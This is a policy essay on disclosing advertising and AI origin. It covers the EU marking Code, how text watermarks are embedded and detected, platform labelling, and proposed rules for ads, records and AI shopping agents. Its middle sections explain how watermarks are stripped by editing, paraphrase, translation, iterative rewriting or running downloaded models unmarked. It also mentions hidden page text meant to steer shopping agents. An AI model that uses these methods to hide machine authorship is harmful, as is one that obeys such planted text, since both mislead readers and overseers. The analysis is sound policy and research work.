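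| Fingerprint | In the provider's registry | Loss of metadata and watermark, small changes | Larger changes, loss of the registry |
| Log | In the provider's records | Loss of metadata and watermark | Heavy rewriting, deletion of the records |

Combining the techniques makes sense because they fail in different circumstances. OpenAI has attached C2PA metadata to generated pictures since 2024. In May 2026 it also began adding SynthID, a watermark developed by Google (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

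### The Code of Practice of June 2026

The voluntary Code of Practice that describes the EU's visible icons also explains how providers can meet the marking duty. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code adequate. As of 18 November 2026, the Commission listed 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the part on marking. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

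According to the Code, no single technique is currently effective, interoperable, robust and reliable all at once. It therefore normally requires two layers, signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Fingerprinting and logging are optional. The Code doesn't name a metadata standard, but according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, only C2PA fits the Code's description.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes two cases in which one layer of marking is enough. The first is a system inside a closed physical product that keeps control of its output. The second is free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, which needs only a watermark because it has no file to hold metadata. Free-form text under 200 tokens (about 150 words) doesn't need a watermark either.

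Signatories also promise to keep any metadata they recognise when someone feeds a marked file into the signatories' AI systems. They must prohibit users from deliberately removing marks and must not offer or advertise tools for doing so. These promises help when a picture passes from one AI tool to another, but they don't bind a website that only hosts the picture.

A mark is of little use without a detector, so signatories must provide one, normally for free. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for unusually heavy use, but regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers always get free, unlimited access. Providers may restrict text detectors to verified experts because text watermarks are less reliable than other watermarks.

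Anthropic and OpenAI have both used this exception. Anyone can check a file for Claude's credentials with a free tool, but Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* states that the company's text detector is still in private preview, open to eligible organisations and selected businesses. OpenAI restricts its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". An ordinary reader therefore can't use either company's detector to check whether AI wrote a testimonial.

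This restriction has reasonable grounds. A false accusation could badly harm a student or a freelance writer, and anyone with unlimited access to a detector could keep editing a text until it passed, just as an advertiser can test ads against an ad blocker. But the restriction also means that the people the rule is meant to protect have to rely on someone else to run the check.

A fact-checker with a suspicious picture may currently have to run each provider's detector in turn. Signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can build a common way of sending queries to the right detector, add a publicly readable "signpost" to the content that identifies which detector to use, run a shared detector, or use a comparably good alternative. It is less clear how well the detectors must perform. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina,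 2026) notes that there are no widely accepted benchmarks yet, so providers will initially rely on their own tests.

### How a text watermark works

Text is particularly difficult to watermark because a word can't be changed imperceptibly, as a pixel can. A watermark has to use the choices a language model makes between equally suitable words. In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the method that is simplest to explain, and many later watermarks built on it.

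A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The method adds these steps:

1. Combine the preceding token with a secret key to produce a random-looking number.
2. Use that number to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a share γ of all tokens, for example half.
3. Add a small bonus to the score of every green token, then let the model choose as usual.

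The lists change with every new token, so no particular word becomes noticeably common. To check a text, the detector uses the same key to recreate the lists and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model or the original request.

If a person wrote the text without knowing the key, each token has a chance γ of being green. Among T tokens, the expected number of green ones is γT, and the variance is Tγ(1−γ). If the detector counts g green tokens, it calculates

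z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce. A cautious detector might report a watermark only if z is above 4. About three in 100,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

With γ = 0.5, three passages might give these results:

| Passage | Expected green tokens | Green tokens found | z | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
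|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 100 | 130 | 4.2 | About 1 in 90,000 |
| 60 tokens | 30 | 39 | 2.3 | About 1 in 100 |
| 200 tokens after a paraphrase | 100 | 110 | 1.4 | About 1 in 13 |

The first two passages are both 65% green tokens, but only the longer one gives convincing evidence. At that share, z equals 0.3 times the square root of the length, so a passage needs about 178 tokens to reach a z of 4, which is close to the Code's threshold of 200.

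A provider could make a shorter passage detectable by favouring green tokens more strongly. For a 60-token passage to score above 4, at least 46 of its tokens (77%) would have to be green. The model would then often have to pass over the best word because it was red. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts, and that the drafters had discussed the 200-token threshold with major providers.

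The exemption makes sense technically, but it leaves out much of the text that matters in advertising. The 515-word article for Bank of America in Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment would be long enough to need a watermark if AI had written it, but a slogan, an Instagram caption or the two-sentence recommendation of Fellmark boots would be too short. An advertiser who wants a hundred fake reviews can also have a model write each one separately, and each can be under 150 words.

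### How Claude and ChatGPT mark text

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the watermark as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. After "The weather today was cold and", a model might be equally likely to choose "overcast" or "grey", and normally a random number picks between them. With the watermark, a secret key and the last few words determine the choice. Over many sentences, Claude uses each word about as often as it would have anyway, but someone with the key can check whether the choices follow the expected pattern. When Google tried this kind of watermark on some of its Gemini users, their ratings of the answers did not change significantly.

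Any watermark of this type needs words that the model was free to choose. Only "Mathematica" fits after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so that word can't carry a signal. If factual writing reduced the share of green tokens from 65% to 60%, the detector would need 400 tokens instead of 178 to reach a score of 4, according to the formula for green tokens. At 55% it would need 1,600.

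OpenAI's tests of its own watermark, textGrain, show that detection depends on a text's length and subject. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages at 200 tokens, the length at which the Code begins to require a watermark, and in about 95% at 400 tokens. The rates for mathematics were "substantially lower". In an earlier experiment with a different watermark, only about a quarter of typical chatbot replies of around 100 tokens could be detected at a similar false alarm rate.

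The two companies also differ on where they apply the mark. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would mark eligible ChatGPT text in the EU. Developers who use its models through its programming interface (API) get the watermark only if they switch it on. A developer that sells a writing tool in the EU has its own duty to mark the output. But much of the text that European readers see comes from outside the EU, where OpenAI does not mark text by default.

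Developers can also weaken a mark unintentionally. Text from some older Claude models may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes settings such as the temperature, which controls how varied the word choices are.

### Editing, paraphrase and translation

OpenAI's detection rate falls to 17% after somebody changes a quarter of the words. The drop may be this large because each token's signal often depends on the tokens before it. Suppose each green list depends on the four preceding tokens, and an editor replaces a quarter of all tokens at random. A token then still counts reliably only if it and its four predecessors all remain, which happens with a probability of 0.75⁵, or about 24%. In the first passage in the table, the surplus of 30 green tokens would shrink to about seven, and z would drop from 4.2 to 1.0.

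If each list depended on only one preceding token, z would be about 2.4 after the same editing. But outsiders can work out a simpler rule more easily, and someone who knows it can forge the mark as well as remove it.

Translation damages a watermark even more, because it replaces every word. OpenAI had acknowledged the problem two years earlier. The Decoder (2024) reported in August that OpenAI considered its text detector effective against minor changes such as paraphrasing, but "trivial" to get around by translating the text or rewriting it with another model. The company also worried about unfairness to people who use ChatGPT to improve their writing in a second language, and did not release the watermark then. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI still describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations", and presents the launch as its response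 to the AI Act.

Watermarks have performed better in some tests. When researchers had GPT-3.5 and other models paraphrase text with an improved version of Kirchenbauer's watermark, a marked 200-token passage still scored higher than an unmarked one more than 85% of the time. That would be useful for estimating how much of a large collection of reviews came from a particular model. Accusing a single author requires much stronger evidence, since a passage can score above a typical human text and still fall far short of a z of 4.

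Watermarks in pictures can be vulnerable too. In 2025, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo described an attack that works without access to the detector. After the attack, even the most resistant watermark they tested was detectable in only 43% of pictures.

### Is a permanent watermark possible?

Those results concern particular watermarks, and a better one might resist the same attacks. In 2023, Hanlin Zhang and colleagues argued more generally that, under two assumptions, an attacker can erase any watermark without significantly reducing the quality of the content. The first is that the attacker can judge whether an altered version is as good as the original. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality and that could, after enough repetitions, lead to almost any other good response to the same request.

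Under these assumptions, the attacker can keep making small changes and reject any that reduce quality. After enough rounds, the result is effectively a random good response, unrelated to the one the watermarked model produced. Most good responses can't contain the watermark, because a detector that found it in most of them would constantly flag human writing as AI-generated. So the altered version has almost certainly lost the watermark.

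Most worryingly, the argument doesn't require the attacker to have a model as capable as the one that wrote the text, since recognising a good answer is usually easier than producing one. A defender could reply that the first assumption fails for difficult material, such as a long technical report, where a weak model would not detect an error it had introduced. The second assumption fails for content with few good alternatives, such as a short proof or an exact piece of code, but such content also leaves little room for a watermark because the model has little freedom in writing it. Advertising copy fits both assumptions well, because there are many ways to praise a pair of boots and it is easy to tell whether a sentence does so.

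Cryptographers have, however, designed a watermark and proved that attackers can't remove it without damaging the text if they know too little about what high-quality text looks like. In their experiments on two small models, the strongest attack reduced the detection rate to 50% only by reducing the quality of the text to zero on a scale of 0 to 100. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, since the two results rest on opposite assumptions about the attacker. Which result applies in practice depends on what real attackers know, and anyone with a second capable language model has much of the knowledge that the proof assumes they lack.

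### Models that people run themselves

People who download a model can often generate text without a watermark, so they have no watermark to remove. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) distinguishes methods that mark the text outside the model's computations from those that build the mark into the model's architecture or its generation of text. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can use either kind and keep users away from the code. A user who runs a downloaded model controls the program that picks each token and can leave out the watermarking step.

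The watermark in the cryptographers' experiments was placed in the model's parameters to deal with this situation. The developer of a downloadable model could adopt something similar, but the AI Act puts the duty to mark output on providers of AI systems. The Commission's guidelines only encourage the makers of the underlying models to add marks, as William Fry explains. A company that builds a public chatbot on a downloaded model must therefore mark the output itself. A fraudster who runs the same model on a private computer will ignore the duty, and nobody else can mark that output.

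### What platforms do with marks

Most people see AI-generated pictures and videos on platforms, so whether a mark reaches them depends on what the platform does with the file. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look.

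That test used one video. Around the same time, the news site Indicator published 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled only about 30% of them. Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own tools, which is hard to excuse because each company controlled both the generator and the platform. Rijsbosch and colleagues reported in 2026 that platforms labelled 61% of uploads that had intact standard marks. This may reflect some improvement, although the tests used different content.

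The AI Act does little to correct this, because the marking duty in Article 50(2) falls on the company whose system generated the file, not on a platform that only hosts it.

California and China place more duties on platforms. The United States has no federal requirement to watermark AI-generated content, according to CEPA, a policy institute, so California's AI Transparency Act is among the most important American rules. It applies to providers with more than a million monthly users and requires a "latent disclosure" in generated pictures, video and audio. China calls its marks "implicit labels" and requires them in the metadata of generated files.

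| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that needs a mark | Pictures, audio, video and text | Pictures, audio and video | Pictures, audio, video and text |
| What the mark must convey | That AI generated or altered the content | Provider, system and version, time, and a unique identifier | That the content is AI-generated, the provider, and a reference number |
| Technique | Under the Code, usually signed metadata and a watermark | Any that is permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as feasible | Metadata; watermarks encouraged |
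| Duty of platforms | None under Article 50(2) | From 2027, large platforms must show provenance data and not knowingly strip it | Check uploads for marks and tell viewers what they find |

California's rule would be more useful than the EU's for tracing a fake because its mark identifies which system generated the content and when, but the rule excludes text. China's rules cover text, but copying a paragraph out of a marked file leaves the metadata behind, and the rules only encourage providers to add a watermark that could stay with the copied text.

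China's rules cover the path from generator to viewer most completely because they require platforms to look for marks and display a warning. The same requirement would make an intact mark much more useful in Europe. A person who sees a marked advertisement on Instagram can't reasonably be expected to download the file and run it through a detector, but Meta can check every upload automatically.

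### What a mark can establish

The people most determined to deceive can therefore avoid or remove marks. A defender of marking can reply that most AI-generated content comes from people who don't intend to deceive anyone. A small shop that uses a well-known image generator probably won't know that the file has a mark, let alone try to remove it. If the platform reads the mark, it can add a label without relying on the shop's honesty or memory. This is an advantage over the rules on influencers, under which the platform often learns about a payment only if the influencer declares it.

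Marks also make some deception harder. An advertiser who wants to remove them needs another tool or some extra work, and may break the provider's terms. This is a minor obstacle for a professional fraudster, but it may deter someone acting on impulse. These are good reasons to require marks, as long as nobody relies on them to catch fraudsters.

A detected mark is useful evidence, but people can easily read too much into it. A valid Content Credential from Anthropic shows that Claude processed the file, but the file may have been a photograph that somebody asked Claude to convert. Claude's text watermark shows that Claude was probably involved at some point. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned press officers that a release written by a person might acquire a mark when they used Claude to tidy it up or translate it. Anthropic later explained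 that light proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's own words for the watermark to be detected, but that Claude chooses every word of a translation.

The mark can therefore give the wrong impression about who wrote an advertisement. An article that a copywriter wrote in Danish and Claude translated into English carries a watermark. If Claude writes an article and a copywriter thoroughly rewords it, the watermark may disappear. The presence or absence of a watermark doesn't show who paid for the article, and Claude's mark contains nothing that identifies the user.

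Researchers have shown that a model trained on watermarked text can learn to reproduce the watermark in its own writing. This could help a developer discover that a competitor had trained a model on its output. But it also means that a watermark may point to a company whose model never wrote the text.

A missing mark establishes much less, because either a person or a machine could have written the text. Machine-generated text may be too short to carry a detectable mark, or editing may have removed it. Text from a model that people run themselves, or from a service outside the EU, may never have been marked. A detector may also miss a mark that is there, and without a common system, one company's detector can't recognise another company's watermark.

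Suppose AI wrote 500 of 1,000 long product descriptions, and a service that watermarks its text produced 200 of those. A detector that finds 80% of the watermarks will flag 160 descriptions. AI wrote 340 of the remaining 840, so a description with no detected watermark still has about a 40% chance of being AI-written, down from 50%, even if the detector never flags human writing by mistake. That drop is far too small to justify calling an individual text human-made.

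## What a disclosure rule would need to demand

Even a detector that never missed a watermark would not show who had paid for a product description. In Europe, payment falls under advertising law and AI origin under the AI Act, while much of what a shop's server sends to a shopping agent falls under neither. A rule without these gaps would have to:

1. require disclosure of who paid for a message and on whose behalf it appears, as well as whether AI made it;
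2. join each visible label to a machine-readable mark of the same fact;
3. judge labels by how many people in the real audience recognise the ad;
4. let people inspect whatever others address to software acting for them;
5. oblige AI agents to pass on the disclosures they receive;
6. require records of who paid;
7. oblige platforms to preserve labels and marks.

Versions of most of these requirements already exist, but each covers only one kind of advertising or one kind of company. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, is the latest attempt at something broader. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that keeps the directive's substance but applies directly in every member state. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), direct application would allow the Commission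 to enforce the rules itself in some cross-border cases, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force, so probably not before 2028.

### Payment, principal and AI origin

A disclosure rule would need to cover both who is paying and what is artificial. People who are told that a chatbot is an AI may not know that a hotel pays for its recommendations, and people who see a "Sponsored" label may not know that the happy customer in the ad doesn't exist. The EU's regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, comes closest to a full disclosure of interests. Since October 2025, every political ad has needed a label that identifies it as political and names its sponsor and, where relevant, whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. The label must also mention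 any election or vote the ad concerns and any targeting. Naming the controlling party is useful because the sponsor may be a new, unknown association. But the label doesn't cover AI, so a political ad with a cloned voice needs a separate disclosure under Article 50 of the AI Act.

The Digital Fairness Act would require influencers to label every paid post "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", and would require brands to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that the influencers they pay comply. This would end the improvised thank-yous that European authorities found in 2024. But it would probably not make most covert posts obvious, since the clearest labels in the ASA's 2025 experiment raised recognition by only about eight percentage points.

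AI origin needs a more selective rule. If everything made with AI had to carry a visible label, even an accurate image of a sofa in an imaginary living room would need one, and shoppers would learn to ignore the label. It would be better to require a visible label only where AI origin changes what people would conclude about a person, a voice or an event. In other cases the information could stay in the mark for anyone who wants to find it.

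In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including labels. The main precedent for advertising is the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that a state may require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome.

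A short statement of who paid for an ad should pass this test. A required AI label is less certain to pass, because a label on an honest picture prevents no deception. In 2014, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld country-of-origin labels on meat in *American Meat Institute v. USDA*, even though the government was not trying to correct any deception. An AI label also discloses where something came from, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether *Zauderer* covers disclosures that don't correct deception.

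The government has much less power to require labels outside commercial advertising. In July 2024, the satirist Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign ad with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris. California then passed a law against deceptive election content that exempted satire only if it carried a label at least as large as the largest other text in the video. The label would have filled the screen on Kohls's video. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal district judge blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. Political satire has stronger protection than advertising, and the judge also thought that a label of that size would drown out the message.

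An American version of the first requirement would therefore have to apply only to commercial messages and keep labels short enough to leave room for the ad. It would not have covered the Zurich researchers' comments on Reddit, because they didn't promote a product.

### One fact in two forms

People often miss labels, and they cannot see marks at all. In a footnote to their 2017 paper, Storey and colleagues imagined an arrangement that would combine the two, in which websites "merely mark up ads" and the browser displays the disclosure. They gave no details, but it could work like this:

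1. The publisher adds a standard record to the code of each ad, stating that it is an ad, who paid and on whose behalf it appears. The same record could include AI origin.
2. The browser reads the record and draws the label itself, in the same place and style on every site.
3. Users choose how prominent the label should be. One might want a thin border, another a coloured panel over the whole ad, and a blind user a spoken notice.

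The third step motivated the idea, since Storey and colleagues observed that people may need different levels of visual cues to recognise ads comfortably. Publishers also have little reason to design a conspicuous label, and the second step would remove that conflict of interest if the browser maker sells no advertising.

Since 2019, Google has asked websites to add the word "sponsored" to the code of paid links so that its ranking software can take the payment into account. Readers don't normally see the word, although browsers could easily display it.

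If only the browser displayed disclosures, an ad without a record would look like ordinary content, and people who relied on their browser would be more likely to trust it. A screenshot would also lose the record. The publisher's own label should therefore stay on the page, alongside a record that contains the same facts. Software could then compare the two, and a regulator could treat either one without the other as a breach in itself.

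A serious objection from publishers is that a reliable mark on every ad would let an ad blocker remove them all with a line or two of code. Honest publishers would lose revenue, while those who left the mark off would keep theirs. Publishers can detect ad blockers and refuse access to people who use them, as many have done. Storey and colleagues found 40 different detection methods on 50 such sites, but their own stealthy ad blocker went undetected on all 50. They also concluded that American law generally permits ad blocking. The mark would therefore shift bargaining power from publishers to readers, and some publishers would probably need to charge readers or show them ads they mind less.

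Some browser makers also depend on advertising. Google, which makes the most widely used browser, Chrome, earns most of its money from ads. A law that relied on browsers would have to require their makers to display the record, or at least to allow extensions that display it. Such extensions are feasible, since the 2017 prototype highlighted ads instead of blocking them and had about 30,000 users.

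Adding disclosures could also make people stop reading them. California's Proposition 65 warnings about chemicals appear on so many products and buildings that few people act on them, and Europeans routinely dismiss cookie banners without reading them. This is a good argument against adding visible labels. It is a weaker argument against marks, because a browser could combine payment, principal and AI origin in one notice and let users hide whichever facts they don't care about.

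### Testing labels on the people who see them

Regulators mostly judge a label by looking at it, but this can be a very poor guide to whether readers will recognise the advertising. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, about nine in ten readers failed to recognise the bank's article as advertising. The FTC's test is closer to what a disclosure rule needs because it depends on what consumers perceive, but advertisers don't have to measure that perception before they publish.

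Drug companies in the EU have to test the leaflets in medicine packets on patients. Under the Commission's guideline on readability, at least 90% of participants should find a given piece of information, and 90% of those should show that they understand it. That comes to 81% overall, or about 16 people in a typical test of 20. If ads had to meet a similar standard, most of the influencer posts in the British experiments would fail, whatever their label. The Boots post, in which the influencer waved the products at the camera, would narrowly pass without a label.

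A test of whether viewers recognise ads also has to count unpaid posts mistaken for ads. The regulator could take the share of viewers who identify a paid post as an ad and subtract the share who say the same of a comparable unpaid post. In the ASA's 2025 experiment, the difference between influencer ads and genuine reviews was only three percentage points.

Small firms could not afford to test whether people recognise every post as an ad. A survey of 400 people measures recognition to within about five percentage points, but it would cost a florist far more than the ad itself. Dolejš writes in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the Digital Fairness Act would apply to traders of every size, and that authorities would consider a firm's size only when setting penalties. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, exempts micro and small platforms from its rule on identifying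 ads.

Platforms could bear most of the cost instead. Instagram could test its "Paid partnership" notice on several common kinds of post, and a florist who used the tested format would be presumed to comply. The presumption would have to be rebuttable, because the same notice can work on a product demonstration and fail on a set of holiday pictures. This would also give advertisers some certainty before they publish, which a test of actual recognition alone would not.

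European law would still have to change, because the average-consumer test is explicitly not statistical and the Digital Fairness Act keeps the directive's substance.

### What agents receive and what they pass on

A label tested on people doesn't help someone whose AI agent does the reading. Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, examines this problem in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, published in July 2026 by CERRE, a think tank on regulation. EU consumer law assumes that a human makes the purchase, so its disclosures are designed around the limits of human attention, which agents do not share. The law also protects people from manipulative interfaces but offers no equivalent protection to the agents that act for them.

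Busch first identifies an opportunity for agents to receive far more detailed disclosures than "Sponsored". A travel site could tell an agent how much each hotel paid and how many places it gained in the ranking. Busch proposes "compliance by protocol", in which companies would build duties such as disclosure and consent into the technical rules by which agents trade. For example, a protocol could reject any offer that leaves the payments field blank. A seller could still enter a false answer, but a regulator could then prosecute an express lie instead of an omission.

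The Digital Fairness Act partly addresses this. According to the law firm William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026), Article 26 covers companies that offer consumers software agents that can conclude contracts for them. On first use, consumers would choose whether to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet criteria such as a maximum price, or none. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest involving the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whichever setting the consumer chose.

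Suppose an agent that is free to use earns a commission from one hotel chain. It could book an independent hotel without asking the user, but would have to ask before booking a room with the chain. An agent funded only by subscriptions would rarely have to ask, so the rule gives providers a commercial reason to avoid conflicts of interest.

As William Fry describes it, however, this duty concerns payments to the agent's provider. If a hotel pays a travel site for the top place in its list, the agent's provider receives nothing and may have no conflict of interest. The fifth requirement would cover this case by requiring the agent to report that the hotel it chose had paid for its place. It would also have applied when an agent repeated a banner's mention of a champagne reception without saying that the banner was an ad.

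An agent that passed on every disclosure would overwhelm its user, since it might read hundreds of listings before buying one thing. It could pass on only the disclosures about options it recommends or chooses, and provide the rest on request. Users of commission-funded agents may also come to approve confirmation requests without reading them, just as they dismiss cookie banners. Requiring confirmation would work better if the request stated the payment and showed the best option from a merchant that had paid nothing.

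Passing on disclosures doesn't help with text that was meant to deceive the agent. The fourth requirement would therefore let users and regulators read what a seller had sent to the agent, including off-screen descriptions and data exchanged directly between servers. The metatag cases show that courts will consider such content, but only if someone finds it. The AI Act already requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and those who use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months, but an ordinary shopping agent isn't high-risk.

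The rule should demand access to this content, not forbid content that people can't see, because blind people's screen readers rely on hidden descriptions. A seller might object that its offers to agents contain confidential prices, but a customer could already see a price offered to them. There is more force in the objection that nobody would read the logs. Fortunately, a regulator could read only a few. If it inspects a random share q of an agent's logged messages, the chance that it sees at least one of a seller's n deceptive messages is

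P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 1% of items are deceptive, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling works only if the inspector can recognise the deception, which is feasible for an instruction to recommend a product but not for a preference concealed in number sequences.

American courts may also accept that content sent to an agent is in effect addressed to its user. In August 2026, according to Legal 500, the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that Amazon had obtained against Comet, Perplexity's shopping agent. On the evidence available so far, the court appears to have treated the shopper who instructs Comet as the one accessing Amazon's systems for the purposes of the federal computer fraud law. The case was not about disclosure, so it is only an analogy.

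### Records of who paid

No inspection of the words can distinguish a paid recommendation from an identical unpaid one, so the sixth requirement relies on records. The most developed model is Article 39 of the Digital Services Act, which applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. They must keep a public, searchable repository of the ads they show, available to software as well as people. For each ad, the repository includes:

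- its content, including the product or brand;
- on whose behalf it appeared, and who paid if that was someone else;
- when it ran and how many people it reached;
- the main criteria used to target or exclude groups of people.

The entry must stay up for a year after the ad last appeared. The repository must also include posts that users have declared to be commercial through the platform's tool. The Digital Fairness Act would require influencers to use that tool, so on very large platforms a compliant influencer's ads would enter the public record. That record may be more valuable than the prescribed wording, because researchers could compare declared posts with undeclared ones.

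Article 39 doesn't cover the price of an ad. If a platform removes an ad because it seems illegal or breaks the platform's terms, the repository must omit the ad's content and the names of the advertiser and payer. This keeps platforms from republishing a scam, but it also removes the information fraud investigators most need. A confidential copy for regulators would solve the problem, and would have made it harder for Meta to clean up its ad library before the Japanese authorities searched it. Platforms have also been slow to comply. In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because its repository was hard to use and lacked details such as an ad's content and who had paid for it.

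The political advertising regulation requires more information and longer record-keeping. Each ad must include a transparency notice or show where to find one. The notice identifies the sponsor and payer and gives their contact details. It also states how much was spent on the ad and the campaign, and whether the money came from public or private sources and from inside or outside the EU, and it links to official information about the election. Publishers must keep the notices for seven years, and companies that provide advertising services must keep records of what they did and what they charged.

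These duties apparently led Google and Meta to stop selling political advertising in the EU before the regulation applied in full. Both cited legal uncertainty and requirements they considered unworkable. They could not so easily abandon commercial advertising, which provides most of their income, but smaller companies might if the same duties applied. A general rule would do better to follow Article 39, with full public repositories for the largest services and simple records of contracts and invoices for everyone else, which most firms already keep for tax purposes.

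Chatbots complicate a public ad repository because each ad may be a new sentence written for one user. Publishing these sentences could reveal users' illnesses or debts. Article 39 already excludes personal data about people who saw an ad, so for chatbots the public record would have to list the advertiser, the product, the payment terms and the instructions given to the model. The operator could keep a sample of answers for auditors. Advertisers' privacy deserves some protection too, since many influencers work from home. The Digital Fairness Act would therefore exempt influencers who don't sell directly to consumers from giving a geographical address when promoting a product.

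A record of payment doesn't prove that the payment changed an answer. To find out whether it did, an auditor with access to the operator's system could ask the chatbot the same questions with and without the contract in force. If the chatbot recommended the Fellmark boots in 40% of 1,000 answers with the contract and 25% of 1,000 without it, the difference would be 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points. Outsiders can't run this test because they don't know when a contract is in force.

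In the United States, even a duty to publish such records may be unconstitutional. Maryland required online publishers to disclose who had bought political ads and to keep records for the state to inspect. A group of newspapers sued, and in *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019) a federal appeals court held that the law probably violated the First Amendment as applied to them. The court's reasoning concerned political speech and neutral publishers who had done nothing wrong, so a record-keeping duty on companies that sell commercial recommendations would be easier to defend.

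### What platforms do with labels and marks

A record helps only those who look for it, and most people will rely on what a platform shows them. The Washington Post and Indicator found that platforms often show nothing. The EU's guidelines encourage platforms to preserve marks but don't require it. The seventh requirement would adopt duties from California and China and extend them to marks that disclose payment. California will prohibit large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data from 2027, and China requires platforms to check for marks and tell viewers what they find.

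Platforms have a legitimate reason to strip metadata, since it can include the location where a photograph was taken. But a platform can delete the location and keep the record of AI origin or payment, although it may have to sign the file again if the original signature covered both.

In the United States, a rule against platforms deleting a mark could also conflict with Section 230, a federal statute that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The judge in the *Kohls* litigation held in August 2025 that Section 230 conflicted with a second Californian law, which required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. A rule against deleting a mark stands a better chance because it is narrower than a duty to judge whether content is deceptive. But a platform could still argue that deciding what to display with a post is part of publishing it.

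### Advertisers who ignore the rules

Fraudsters will not add a payment mark to a scam. Three retail trade associations made a version of this argument the day after the Commission published its proposal. In EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), they call for effective enforcement and warn against unnecessary burdens on businesses that already comply. They have an obvious interest in lighter rules, but new duties alone would fall mainly on honest advertisers. Storey and colleagues also recommended better enforcement of the existing laws on misleading advertising, which they called a "light-touch" way to help ad blockers.

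Liability can work where disclosure doesn't, because it applies to companies that profit from fraud and can be found. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed on new payment rules under which a platform that learns of fraudulent content and fails to remove it will be liable to banks that have refunded the victims.

A simple calculation shows how liability could change a platform's decisions. Suppose an advertiser brings in revenue r, the chance that it is a fraudster is p, and its victims would lose L if it is. A platform that bears none of the losses gains by keeping every advertiser. If it has to cover them all, keeping the advertiser pays only while

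p · L < r

With r at $100 and L at $1,000, the platform should drop the advertiser once p exceeds 10%. Meta's internal documents described a threshold of 95%.

The lower threshold would also exclude honest advertisers, because nine out of ten advertisers with a 10% chance of being fraudsters are honest. Full liability might therefore lead platforms to turn away many small businesses. Checking identities first, as Taiwan requires, would separate honest advertisers from fraudsters and do less harm than banning both.

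Disclosure duties can still help against fraud. If nearly all honest ads carried a payment mark, an unmarked sales pitch would be more suspicious than it is now. A regulator could also penalise a missing mark quickly, without having to prove that the product was a scam or find anyone who had lost money.

### Five cases

The table shows how the seven requirements would apply to five cases. It starts from current EU law, without the Digital Fairness Act.

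| | Banner altered to evade detectors | Paid sentence in a chatbot's answer | Honest AI-made ad | Hidden text on a product page | Purchase negotiated by two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Present law** | Lawful if people recognise the ad | Unlawful if unlabelled, but hard to prove | Must be recognisable as an ad; needs an AI mark | Unlawful if misleading or an unfair comparison | Consumer law covers the sale; the agents' messages need no AI mark |
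| **Payment, principal and AI origin** | Adds little | Names the payer | Adds little | Names the seller as the source | Discloses payments and both principals |
| **Label joined to a mark** | Software reads the mark, not the picture | Browser can highlight the sentence | Adds payment to the AI mark | Separates advertising from accessibility text | Puts payments into the messages |
| **Measured recognition** | Adds little | Tests whether users notice the label | Tests whether viewers recognise the ad | Adds nothing | Adds nothing |
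| **Inspection** | Adds nothing | Adds nothing, unless an agent reads the answer | Adds nothing | Shopper can read the text | Both principals can read the exchange |
| **Passing on disclosures** | Helps if an agent reads the page | Helps if an agent reads the answer | Helps if an agent reads the ad | Agent reports the source | Buyer learns of paid placement |
| **Records** | Identify the payer | Prove the payment | Add little | Help if someone else paid for the text | Prove payments that the messages omit |
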